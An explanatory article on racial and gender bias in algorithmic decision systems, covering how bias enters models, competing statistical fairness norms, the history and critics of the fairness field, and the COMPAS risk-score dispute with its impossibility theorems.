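# Racial and Gender Bias in Algorithms and the Turn to Fairness Norms

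## How algorithmic bias arises and how fairness is measured

Algorithmic bias is an unjust or harmful difference in how a computer system treats groups of people. Institutions use such systems to help decide whom to hire, which defendants to release before trial, and who gets a loan or extra medical care. During the 2010s, researchers, journalists and activists found many systems that worked less well for women or Black people, or gave them worse results. Computer scientists, companies and regulators responded mainly with fairness norms, which are rules a system must meet to count as fair. Most of these norms compare a statistic, such as the share of applicants accepted, across groups.

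A measured difference of this kind is a disparity, which is not necessarily an injustice. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss Amazon's free same-day delivery. A 2016 investigation found many US cities where the share of white residents whose neighbourhood qualified was more than double the share of Black residents. Amazon said that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. A system that favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit would not have caused a similar outcry. The racial gap matters because it stems from a history of segregation and may help prolong it, and no statistic alone can establish either point.

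### From data to decision

A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, for example, starts with its records of past borrowers. Each record contains inputs, such as income and credit history, and a label, the recorded quantity the system has to predict. In this case, the label is whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches for the formula that combines the inputs to best match the label across all the records. This formula is the model. It gives each new applicant a score, which ideally equals the share of people with the same inputs who repay. The bank approves everyone who scores above a threshold it sets.

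The threshold depends on how the bank weighs its mistakes. If a bad loan costs it as much as turning away a good customer, a threshold of 50% is best. If bad loans cost more, the bank should set it higher. Scores and thresholds don't require advanced technology. The body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) is also a score, and a doctor who treats everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes is applying a threshold to it.

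### Where bias enters

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses two hypothetical cases to show that "biased data" is too vague a diagnosis to act on. In the first, an engineer notices that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. The training data included too few women, and the detector improves when she collects more pictures of them. In the second, a colleague's model for rating job candidates seldom recommends women, and collecting more data on women changes nothing. The model already had plenty of examples, but its label was a human rating that undervalued women, and further ratings from the same source carried the same error.

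Suresh and Guttag list six points at which harm can enter. The four most directly related to race and gender also appear in recent work such as *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harms from AI projects.

Past discrimination can affect an algorithm's results even when its data are accurate. Black Americans have on average less wealth and income than white Americans, so a loan model will tend to give them lower scores, and better measurement would not change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry describes the worry as one of compounding: if earlier injustice produced the wealth gap, a bank that acts on the gap carries that injustice into a new domain.

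Training samples can underrepresent some groups. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it were worse at recognising a bridegroom in photographs from India or Pakistan. Even a sample proportional to the population can fail, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will supply 5% of the examples, which may be too few for the model to work well on its members.

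The label may be a poor measure of what its users care about. Doctors more often miss or misdiagnose women's conditions when self-reported pain is a symptom, so "diagnosed with the condition" undercounts the women who have it. Such a label is a proxy, a variable used in place of another, as arrests are for crime and medical spending can be for medical need. Barocas and colleagues consider errors in the label especially serious because they are certain to distort the predictions, while errors in an input may not. Label errors can also reinforce themselves. If an employer watches one group of workers more closely, it will record more of their mistakes, which will then seem to justify the closer watch.

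Finally, bias can arise from how people use an algorithm's output. According to a 2019 study by Albright, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when judges were free to depart from bail recommendations based on risk scores, they did so more often for Black defendants, imposing cash bail that the recommendation had not included. The purpose of a score matters too. A tool that wrongly flags more Black prisoners as likely to reoffend harms them if the flag keeps them in prison, but the same disparity looks quite different if the flag brings an offer of helpful services.

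### Why deleting race or gender is not enough

Removing race and gender from the inputs, which specialists call fairness through unawareness, usually fails to prevent bias because other inputs carry the same information. US housing is segregated, so a postcode is a good clue to a person's race. Weaker clues can be combined. Barocas and colleagues note that visiting Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A whole browsing history contains many such clues, which together can identify gender with high accuracy. If gender helped to predict the label before it was removed, the learning algorithm will tend to find an equivalent formula that uses these proxies.

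Removing race from a model's inputs can create a disparity where there was none. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical car insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving but knows the colour of each car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, for reasons unrelated to how they drive, and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by colour alone, it will overcharge them. Adding race to a simple linear model lets the insurer subtract the part of the colour preference that race accounts for, which leaves a measure of aggression.

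The bank also cannot correct a biased label by changing the inputs. And an organisation that keeps no record of race or gender anywhere will struggle to find out whether its system has a disparity, since comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to which.

### Three norms that compare groups

Suppose a bank tests its model on 200 applicants, 100 from Group A and 100 from Group B. It lends to all of them to learn who repays, then compares the results with what the model would have decided. The model scores each applicant either high or low, and the bank's rule is to approve those with high scores. The figures are invented.

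| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, repaid | 40 | 16 |
| High score, did not repay | 10 | 4 |
| Low score, repaid | 10 | 16 |
| Low score, did not repay | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group recorded as having the outcome being predicted. Here it is the share who repaid, 50% in Group A and 32% in Group B. In the formulas, G is a person's group, S is the score, D = 1 means the rule approves the loan, and Y = 1 means the person repaid. The upright bar means "given that", so P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of approval given that the applicant belongs to Group A.

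Demographic parity is the norm that each group is selected at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The rule approves 50 of 100 people in Group A and 20 of 100 in Group B, so it misses demographic parity by 30 percentage points. Demographic parity does not depend on who repaid, which is an advantage for anyone who distrusts the label or thinks all groups have an equal claim to the good. It is also a weakness, because a company could satisfy the norm by hiring men and women at the same rate while choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women. The women hired would then appear to perform worse, and that record would count against the next women to apply.

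Error-rate parity is the norm that false positive and false negative rates are the same for each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The first line shows false positives, which here are approvals of people who did not repay. The rate is 10 out of 50 in Group A (20%) and 4 out of 68 in Group B (about 6%). The denominator is everyone who did not repay, not everyone approved. The second line shows false negatives, which are refusals of people who did repay. The bank's rule turns away 10 out of 50 such borrowers in Group A (20%) and 16 out of 32 in Group B (50%). Which error harms the person being assessed depends on which outcome counts as "positive". False negatives do the harm in lending, where the positive result is welcome, but false positives do in predictions of crime, where it is unwelcome.

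*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced "equalized odds", the norm that error rates should be equal across groups, and a weaker version, "equal opportunity", that covers only people whose outcome is positive. The argument for equalized odds is that it shows who is harmed by a system's mistakes. One objection is that when base rates differ, even the most accurate possible model will generally have unequal error rates, so a bank that insists on equality must accept worse predictions for some group. A more serious problem is the label, the recorded outcome against which predictions are checked.

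The norm of equal error rates assumes that the label is accurate for each person. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, police make more arrests where they patrol more heavily. A model can have equal error rates measured against those arrests and still reproduce the effect of the patrols in its predictions about the people who live there.

Calibration is the norm that a given score means the same probability of the outcome in every group. For every score s:

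P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

Among high scorers, 40 of 50 people in Group A and 16 of 20 in Group B repaid, or 80% of each group. Among low scorers, 10 of 50 in Group A and 16 of 80 in Group B repaid, or 20% of each, so the model is calibrated. A stricter version of calibration also requires the score to equal the probability of repayment, so that 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers calibration necessary for fairness because using a score that meant different things for different groups would involve treating people differently because of their group. Lily Hu replies that unless a model is perfectly accurate, one calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, will be miscalibrated for some other group to which the same people belong.

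So the same model, on the same 200 people, meets one norm and fails two. The bank could try debiasing, which means changing a system's data, training or outputs so that it meets a norm. To reach demographic parity, it might approve 30 more people from Group B, chosen at random from the low scorers. About 6 of them would repay and 24 would not. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 50%, but only 44% of approved borrowers in Group B would repay, against 80% in Group A. Group B's false negative rate would fall from 50% to about 31%, and its false positive rate would rise from 6% to about 41%. Computer scientists proved in 2016 that whenever base rates differ, no imperfect model can satisfy both calibration and error-rate parity.

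### Norms for individuals

Averages over groups can hide unfairness to particular people, and two other norms start from the individual.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed individual fairness, the norm that people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar treatment. Mathematically, two people's chances of each result may differ by no more than the distance between them on an agreed scale of similarity.

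Counterfactual fairness, a norm from Kusner and colleagues, requires that a person get the same result they would have got if their race or gender had been different. The imagined change must carry through to everything that race or gender influences, so in the insurance example, changing a driver's race may also change the colour of the car.

Both norms need something the data cannot supply. Individual fairness needs a measure of how similar people are, which Dwork and colleagues suggest a regulator or a civil rights organisation might provide. Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows that two causal models can fit the same data and predict the same result for every possible experiment, yet imply different conclusions about whether a system is counterfactually fair.

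### Structural injustice

All of these norms are standards for how a system treats the people it scores. The political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, described a kind of injustice that cannot be traced to a single decision. In her example, Sandy, a white single mother of two, has to leave her flat because a developer plans to convert the building into condominiums. The few flats near the suburban mall where she works as a sales clerk are very expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, a standard requirement among landlords. She cannot pay and faces homelessness.

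Sandy has done nothing wrong, and an agent even went out of his way to help her. Young denies that Sandy's situation is bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because a housing market organised this way will predictably leave some people without a decent home they can afford. Young uses the term "structural injustice" for social arrangements that systematically disadvantage whole groups without any single wrongdoer. It arises from the normal actions of many people, including renters, buyers, lenders, developers and planners, most of whom are following accepted rules.

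## How fairness became the main response to bias, 2012 to 2019

### Early evidence

In 2012, Google searches for some people's names brought up adverts suggesting that those people had arrest records. The adverts came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. One read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?", although the company had no arrest record under that name. Searches for three women called Kristen brought up none of its adverts, even though its database held arrest records for two of them.

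The first name was that of Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she tested whether race affected who got such adverts. She began with 63 first names that earlier research and her own observations linked to Black people, such as DeShawn and Latoya, or to white people, such as Brad and Jill. She then found 2,184 full names of real people with those first names online. Where she could judge race from a photograph, 88% of those with Black-associated names appeared Black and 96% of those with white-associated names appeared white. She searched for each full name on Google and on the Reuters news site, which carried Google's adverts, and recorded the adverts that appeared.

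| Site | Names | Instant Checkmate adverts | Suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-associated | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters | White-associated | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google | Black-associated | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google | White-associated | 66 | 53 (80%) |

Sweeney calculated that a gap like the one on Reuters would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The rate of arrest adverts varied a good deal between individual names. Dustin, a white-associated name, drew them 81% of the time, and Imani, a Black-associated name, only 25%. The adverts appeared whether or not the company held an arrest record for the name.

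Sweeney left the cause open. An advertiser could give Google several versions of an advert for the same name. Google showed each version equally often at first, then favoured whichever attracted more clicks. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had supplied the same wording for groups of surnames, without regard to first names. If so, Google's system may have learned the difference from people clicking on arrest adverts more often when a name sounded Black, without anyone at either company intending it. But Sweeney could not see inside Google's system, and Instant Checkmate might have supplied different adverts for different names.

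Safiya Noble, a scholar of information and media, studied Google by closely reading a few pages of results. In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble (2018) describes looking online in 2011 for something to do with her preteen stepdaughter and the girl's cousins. She typed "black girls" and got pornography. On the page she saved that September, half of the first ten results were sexual, three were blogs about the lives of Black women and girls, and one was the site of a British band of white men.

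Noble compared the wording of the results with older stereotypes, such as the "Jezebel" of the slavery era, which portrayed Black women as sexually insatiable. This method can explain why a page of results is degrading, but it cannot show how often such pages appeared or how much worse one group fared than another. Noble found in 2013 that results for searches about Asian, Latina and white girls also presented girls as sexual or commercial objects.

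### Looking past the software

Noble traced offensive search results to commercial search. Google earned its money from advertisers, who could pay for prominence. Its rankings also drew on users' clicks, so the interests of a majority, such as people looking for pornography, could outweigh those of a minority, such as Black girls looking for themselves. Noble objected to a 2013 United Nations campaign that placed Google's suggested endings for phrases such as "women should" over photographs of women's mouths. The campaign treated the suggestions as a reflection of what users want, which she said blamed users and excused the search engine.

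Noble also blamed the way technology companies recruit. In an excerpt from her book in Time, she wrote that Google employed few Black women and that engineering degrees taught almost nothing about the history of racial stereotypes. The results for "black girls" improved about five months after she criticised them in a magazine in 2012, though she did not claim credit. In 2016, an image search for "three black teenagers" returned police mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome pictures. Google adjusted those results too. Noble concluded that the public needed legal protection, because a company that fixed results after each complaint had no need to change how it worked.

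Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, traced the problem to the politics of welfare. Her book *Automating Inequality*, which she discussed in NPR's *'Automating Inequality'* (2018), examines three systems in the United States. Indiana replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres. Over the next three years it denied a million applications for benefits, 54% more than in the previous three. Omega Young lost her benefits for "failure to cooperate" after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer. She won her appeal the day after she died. Los Angeles ranked homeless people by need, but it had 58,000 of them and very little housing, so even a perfect ranking would have left most of them on the street.

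The third system, a model used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicted which children were at risk of abuse. It is the hardest to dismiss because the county involved the public in its design, published the details and had long worked on racial disparities. But the model partly measured maltreatment by a proxy, repeat calls to report a family, and people reported Black and biracial families about three and a half times as often as white ones. Poverty raised a similar problem. In *The High-Tech Poorhouse* (Adler-Bell, 2018), Eubanks said that about 75% of child welfare investigations concerned neglect, which is hard to distinguish from poverty.

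Eubanks argued that such tools continued the work of the nineteenth-century poorhouse, which confined poor people and made them work. In her history, the important change came around 1970, when welfare campaigners had just won a series of Supreme Court cases that made benefits harder to refuse. States responded with computer systems that checked eligibility and looked for fraud. Almost half of people below the poverty line received cash assistance in about 1973, but only 30% did a decade later. The timing fits her account, but it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the computers and how much to the policies they implemented. Eubanks accepted that caseworkers could be racist too, but she said automation moved this bias elsewhere without removing it.

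In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin coined the phrase "the New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce existing inequalities while seeming more objective than the discrimination of the past. The phrase alludes to the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation. She argued that technologies can reproduce inequality without a hateful programmer, because racism shapes what designers treat as normal and which problems institutions ask them to solve.

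Noble wanted regulation of commercial search, Eubanks wanted an end to poverty, and Benjamin wanted people to stop treating technology as separate from racism. None of these remedies involves changing a model. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, Zajko (2020) notes that sociologists had long had more specific terms and theories for much of what AI researchers were calling bias. But the researchers who set the agenda over the next few years were mostly computer scientists.

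### A field of research

Sweeney ended her paper by suggesting that advertising systems could take account of the social and legal effects of the ads they showed. She pointed to *Fairness Through Awareness*, the paper that introduced individual fairness, as a promising start. That paper also had its origins in online advertising. In 2010 the Wall Street Journal had reported that a credit card company was using a tracking network to decide which cards to show visitors to its website. The network sorted people into 66 groups, with names such as "White Picket Fences", and the practice risked steering minorities towards worse offers.

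Dwork and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem. The credit card company says how much it loses by showing each card to each person. The network, which holds the data, then looks for the assignment of cards with the smallest expected loss, subject to the individual fairness norm for every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the agreed distance between the two people, from 0 to 1. M(x) is the set of probabilities with which person x sees each card, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. If there are two cards and two people are 0.1 apart, and one has a 70% chance of seeing the better card, the other must have at least a 60% chance. The company can pursue profit within these limits, and a computer can find the best solution efficiently.

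The idea of a formula for fairness was older than machine learning. Weinberg (2022) recounts in *Rethinking Fairness* that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s devised several for educational and employment tests, after the civil rights movement had raised doubts about such tests. They found that some of the formulas were incompatible with one another, and critics objected that numbers could not capture fairness at all. In the 2010s, computer scientists repeated much of this history, which few of them knew.

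In 2014, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, who had co-written *Fairness Through Awareness*, organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML. It became an annual event, and a larger conference followed in 2018. Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst connected the new research to discrimination law in a 2016 article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. They explained how a model could discriminate without anyone intending it, through its label, its training sample or its proxies for traits such as race, and warned that US law might excuse the model if it predicted well. Also in 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, a score that courts used to predict reoffending, and people began to argue publicly about which fairness norm to use.

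Companies soon turned the research into software, so programmers could test for disparities without having read any of it. In 2018, IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free collection of fairness measures and debiasing methods. Google's What-If Tool, also released in 2018, let users adjust a model's decision threshold and see how the results changed for each group. Both were fairness frameworks, which combine norms with the tools for applying them.

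Fairness also became a standard item in the many statements of AI ethics that companies, governments and professional bodies were publishing. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of these documents, including ones from Deutsche Telekom and an expert group advising the European Commission. Justice or fairness appeared in 68 of them, second only to transparency. The documents disagreed about what fairness meant and how to achieve it, so the count is better evidence that the word was popular than that there was agreement on a norm.

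### Why fairness norms appealed

Fairness norms gave people something to measure. Assessing Noble's complaint about search results required a judgement about history and dignity, but anyone with the data could check whether two groups had the same approval rate. A company could set a target, report progress and announce success.

Fairness norms also resembled discrimination law, from which researchers borrowed many of their terms. Sweeney had already borrowed a test from US employment guidelines, which flag a practice when one group's rate of favourable treatment is less than 80% of another's. Treating a neutral advert as the favourable result, she divided one group's rate of 40% by the other's 52% and got 77%. She acknowledged that the guidelines did not cover adverts, but the comparison showed how serious the gap would be in a setting they did cover.

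Fairness norms fitted a kind of problem engineers already knew. They were used to maximising one quantity while keeping another within limits, and could treat a fairness norm as one more limit. The same few lines of code could also compare groups of borrowers, job applicants or defendants, and some methods could adjust the output of any model without access to its internal workings.

Finally, firms could adopt norms without waiting for new laws, or as a way of avoiding them. Dwork and colleagues described their guarantee as one that "frees the vendor from regulatory concerns", although a regulator might set the measure of similarity. There was a precedent in the 1970s, when civil rights and feminist activists challenged insurers for setting prices by risk group. According to research by Ochigame that Weinberg describes, the industry replied that fairness was a technical question about accurate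 prediction. This drew attention away from the activists' question of whether insurers should sort people this way at all. Technology companies may not have had the same motive, but a voluntary norm left each company free to choose its own test and keep the result private.

### The case for measuring

Defenders of fairness norms could reply that institutions already sorted people, usually in ways that outsiders could not examine. University admissions offices and lenders, for example, each have their own idea of which applicants are alike. Dwork and colleagues wanted organisations to publish these measures of similarity so that the public could dispute and improve them. A written rule can be tested on thousands of cases, and its owner has to defend or change it, whereas a caseworker who quietly favours white families leaves little to dispute.

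Sweeney's study is good evidence for this view. A person who searched only for her own name could easily put one unpleasant advert down to bad luck. The pattern appeared only when Sweeney compared many names, which she could do without knowing how the system worked or what anyone had intended. Her study also suggests how much the argument depends on access to a system's results. The adverts were public, but most scores for loans, jobs and benefits are not. Even with public adverts, Sweeney thanks Harvard's lawyers in her acknowledgements for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats".

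Not all of the early researchers thought that a fair model would make a fair society. Dwork and colleagues described their own work as "local" because it governed one decision at a time, and they quoted an economist's warning that just decisions on a small scale do not automatically produce justice on a large one. The toolkits and ethics statements included such caveats less often.

### Early dissent

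By the end of 2018, some scholars thought fairness was drawing attention away from better questions. Powles and Nissenbaum (2018), in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that academics and businesses were "obsessing over competing constructs" of fairness that they could express mathematically. They argued that bias was a social problem, and that treating it as a computational one hid its causes.

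Powles and Nissenbaum also thought that fixing bias could do harm. *Gender Shades* had recently found that commercial systems that classified faces by gender worked badly on women of colour, and a face recognition system might have the same problem. Collecting more pictures of these women would reduce the errors, but it would also make the women easier to watch. The third objection was that debates about bias distracted people from asking whether anyone should build a given system, and who should decide. Powles and Nissenbaum called for accountability from outside the companies, including the power to stop using systems that did too much harm to society. Their argument is strongest for surveillance, where accuracy can itself be a threat, and weaker for uses such as medical tests, where patients from a neglected group have good reason to want fewer errors.

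*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, examined how several prominent AI ethics statements described the problem and who was supposed to solve it. The statements tended to present AI as inevitable and to make ethics a job for experts, mainly technical ones. They covered how to build systems well, but seldom whether to build them. Greene and colleagues argued that the statements had adopted some of the critics' language but left out their demands for social justice. The wording shows how narrow a range of remedies the organisations were prepared to discuss in public, though not what they went on to do.

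The most detailed criticism came from people who had helped to create the field. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that computer scientists were making a basic mistake when they called a model fair. Programmers learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore whatever lies outside. But fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as a court or an employer, and the model is only one part. Selbst and colleagues described five "traps" that follow from drawing the box too tightly:

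- The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that produces the result, such as the people who act on a score.
- The portability trap is to reuse a method in a setting where its assumptions no longer hold.
- The formalism trap is to suppose that a formula can capture the whole of fairness. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, for example, while firing the same person for another reason may not be, though the outcome is identical.
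- The ripple effect trap is to ignore how a new tool changes the people around it. A score that predicts reoffending may lead judges to care more about keeping dangerous people locked up and less about rehabilitation.
- The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer must involve technology.

Selbst and colleagues illustrate the framing trap with the scores that US judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The developer might promise to keep the racial disparity in the tool's recommendations below a certain level. But the judge makes the decision, and judges often depart from the recommendation.

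In an invented example, 100 white and 100 Black defendants come before a court, and the tool recommends releasing 60 from each group, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. The judges follow every recommendation to detain, but they overrule 5 of the recommendations to release white defendants and 18 of those to release Black defendants. The court therefore releases 55 white defendants and 42 Black defendants, a gap of 13 percentage points. An audit of the tool would find no disparity, because the judges created the gap when they overruled its recommendations.

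Better mathematics would not help if the analysis still covered only the model. Selbst and colleagues recommend widening it to include at least some of the people and rules around the model, and measuring fairness by what happens to defendants. In this example, that means studying how judges use the scores before promising anything about equal treatment. This work is slower, and the result may not apply to the court in the next county. When an institution is too complicated to model, or its members disagree too deeply about what would be fair, Selbst and colleagues say people should be very reluctant to introduce the tool.

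## The COMPAS risk score and the conflict between fairness norms

In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that the score was equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Each could support its case with the same records because they applied different fairness norms. Computer scientists soon proved that no realistic score could have satisfied both norms.

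### What COMPAS predicts and how courts use it

COMPAS is short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer its questionnaire when they arrive in jail. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* counted 137 questions, some of them answered from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included a defendant's education and whether they had a job, but kept the calculation secret. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) notes that the company later said its pretrial risk score used only six inputs and that the other questions concerned defendants' needs.

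Each defendant in Broward received at least three scores, for the risks of reoffending, violent reoffending and failing to appear in court. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

Broward mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Other courts consult risk scores when they set bail, pass sentence or consider parole. Pennsylvania and Virginia let judges use them in sentencing if the sentence stays within accepted guidelines, according to Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the use of a defendant's gender in risk scores because it made them more accurate. Many states and localities use COMPAS, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

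### ProPublica's study

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Its reporters chose Broward because it was a large county that used COMPAS before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. They obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They then searched court records up to April 2016 for the same names and dates of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

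The reporters counted a person as reoffending if that person was arrested again within two years, the period given in Northpointe's guide. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending because, according to the guide, supervision agencies took more interest in such scores. The table gives their results for Black and white defendants with two years of records. "Flagged" means a score of 5 or more.

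| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black people (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white people (23%). These false positive rates were higher for Black defendants, but the false negative rates were higher for white defendants. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had given low scores to 28% of Black people and 48% of white people.

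The gap did not depend on the reporters' choice of cutoff. When they counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. Criminal history did not fully explain the gap either. Among defendants without a new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, gender, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

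ProPublica made a substantial mistake in applying the cutoff date for the two-year follow-up, which left too many reoffenders in the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36% but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. The disparity therefore remains, though the base rates in the table are probably too high.

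### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe preferred to measure the share of people flagged by COMPAS who reoffended, called the positive predictive value (PPV). In ProPublica's table, the PPV is 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). Northpointe argued that a fair tool should have the same PPV for each group, a norm called predictive parity, and that COMPAS came close enough.

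Predictive parity is similar to calibration but applies to a yes-or-no flag. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp checked the numerical COMPAS scores and found that they were also well calibrated by race. A judge who saw a 7 could expect roughly the same chance of a new arrest whether the defendant was Black or white.

That matters to a judge who has only the score and does not yet know whether the defendant will reoffend. A Black defendant who would never have reoffended has more reason to care about ProPublica's figure, which shows how likely such defendants were to get a damaging score anyway.

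### Why both norms cannot hold

Chouldechova showed that the two sets of figures are tied together. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. The tool misses a share FNR of these people, the false negative rate, and correctly flags the rest:

true positives = (1 − FNR) × pN

The PPV gives the number of false positives. If 60% of flagged people reoffend, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true ones. In general:

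false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Substituting the first two lines gives the identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50%. The tool correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, the base rate is 40%. The tool correctly flags 240 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 27%. The tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable, but the false positive rates differ because the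 base rates differ.

They can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives. If a low score must also mean the same thing in each group, the second exception requires no false negatives either, so the prediction must be perfect. Neither exception applied in Broward, where the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The first term of the identity, p/(1 − p), was therefore about 63% larger for Black defendants.

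A designer can choose which norm to break. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS could keep its positive predictive value (PPV) equal across races and lower the Black false positive rate to the white rate, but only by missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. A designer could instead equalise both the false positive and false negative rates by using a different cutoff for each race. A flag would then indicate a different level of risk depending on the defendant's race, which violates Northpointe's norm.

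Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three conditions on the scores themselves, independent of any cutoff. The scores must be calibrated in each group, so that a score of 0.7, for example, means a 70% chance of reoffending. The average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not.

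The reason these conditions conflict is short. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to:

y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x)

With a base rate of 50%, y must equal 1 − x, and with a base rate of 40%, y must equal two-thirds of 1 − x. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning probabilities, including a judge's own estimates.

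### The cost of unequal errors

The theorems do not settle which norm courts should give up. To show how unequal error rates could affect defendants, Chouldechova imagined a court that gives the maximum sentence to defendants flagged as high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the racial gap in average sentences would then equal the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences multiplied by the difference between the racial groups' false positive rates.

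If the maximum sentence is 12 months longer than the minimum, Broward's rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not. Black reoffenders would serve about 2.4 months more than white reoffenders, and both gaps would arise even if the judge never looked at anyone's race.

This is a good reason to measure error rates, but it does not follow that courts should equalise them. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that courts should generally estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone. Suppose detaining a defendant harms society by an amount c and preventing a violent crime benefits it by b. If the defendant has a probability r of committing such a crime, detention is worthwhile when r × b is greater than c, which means r is greater than c/b. A society willing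 to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would set the threshold at 25%.

A single threshold will usually produce racial disparities. In Broward, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) calculated that a single threshold set to detain 30% of Broward's defendants would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants.

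Error rates also differ between groups because they depend on everyone in the group, not only on people near the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of prosecutors who start charging more Black people with minor drug offences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a court used to detain 300 of 1,000 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. Prosecutors then charge another 500 low-risk people, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all. The rate falls to 20%, although the court treats the original defendants as before and the prosecutors have made things worse for Black residents.

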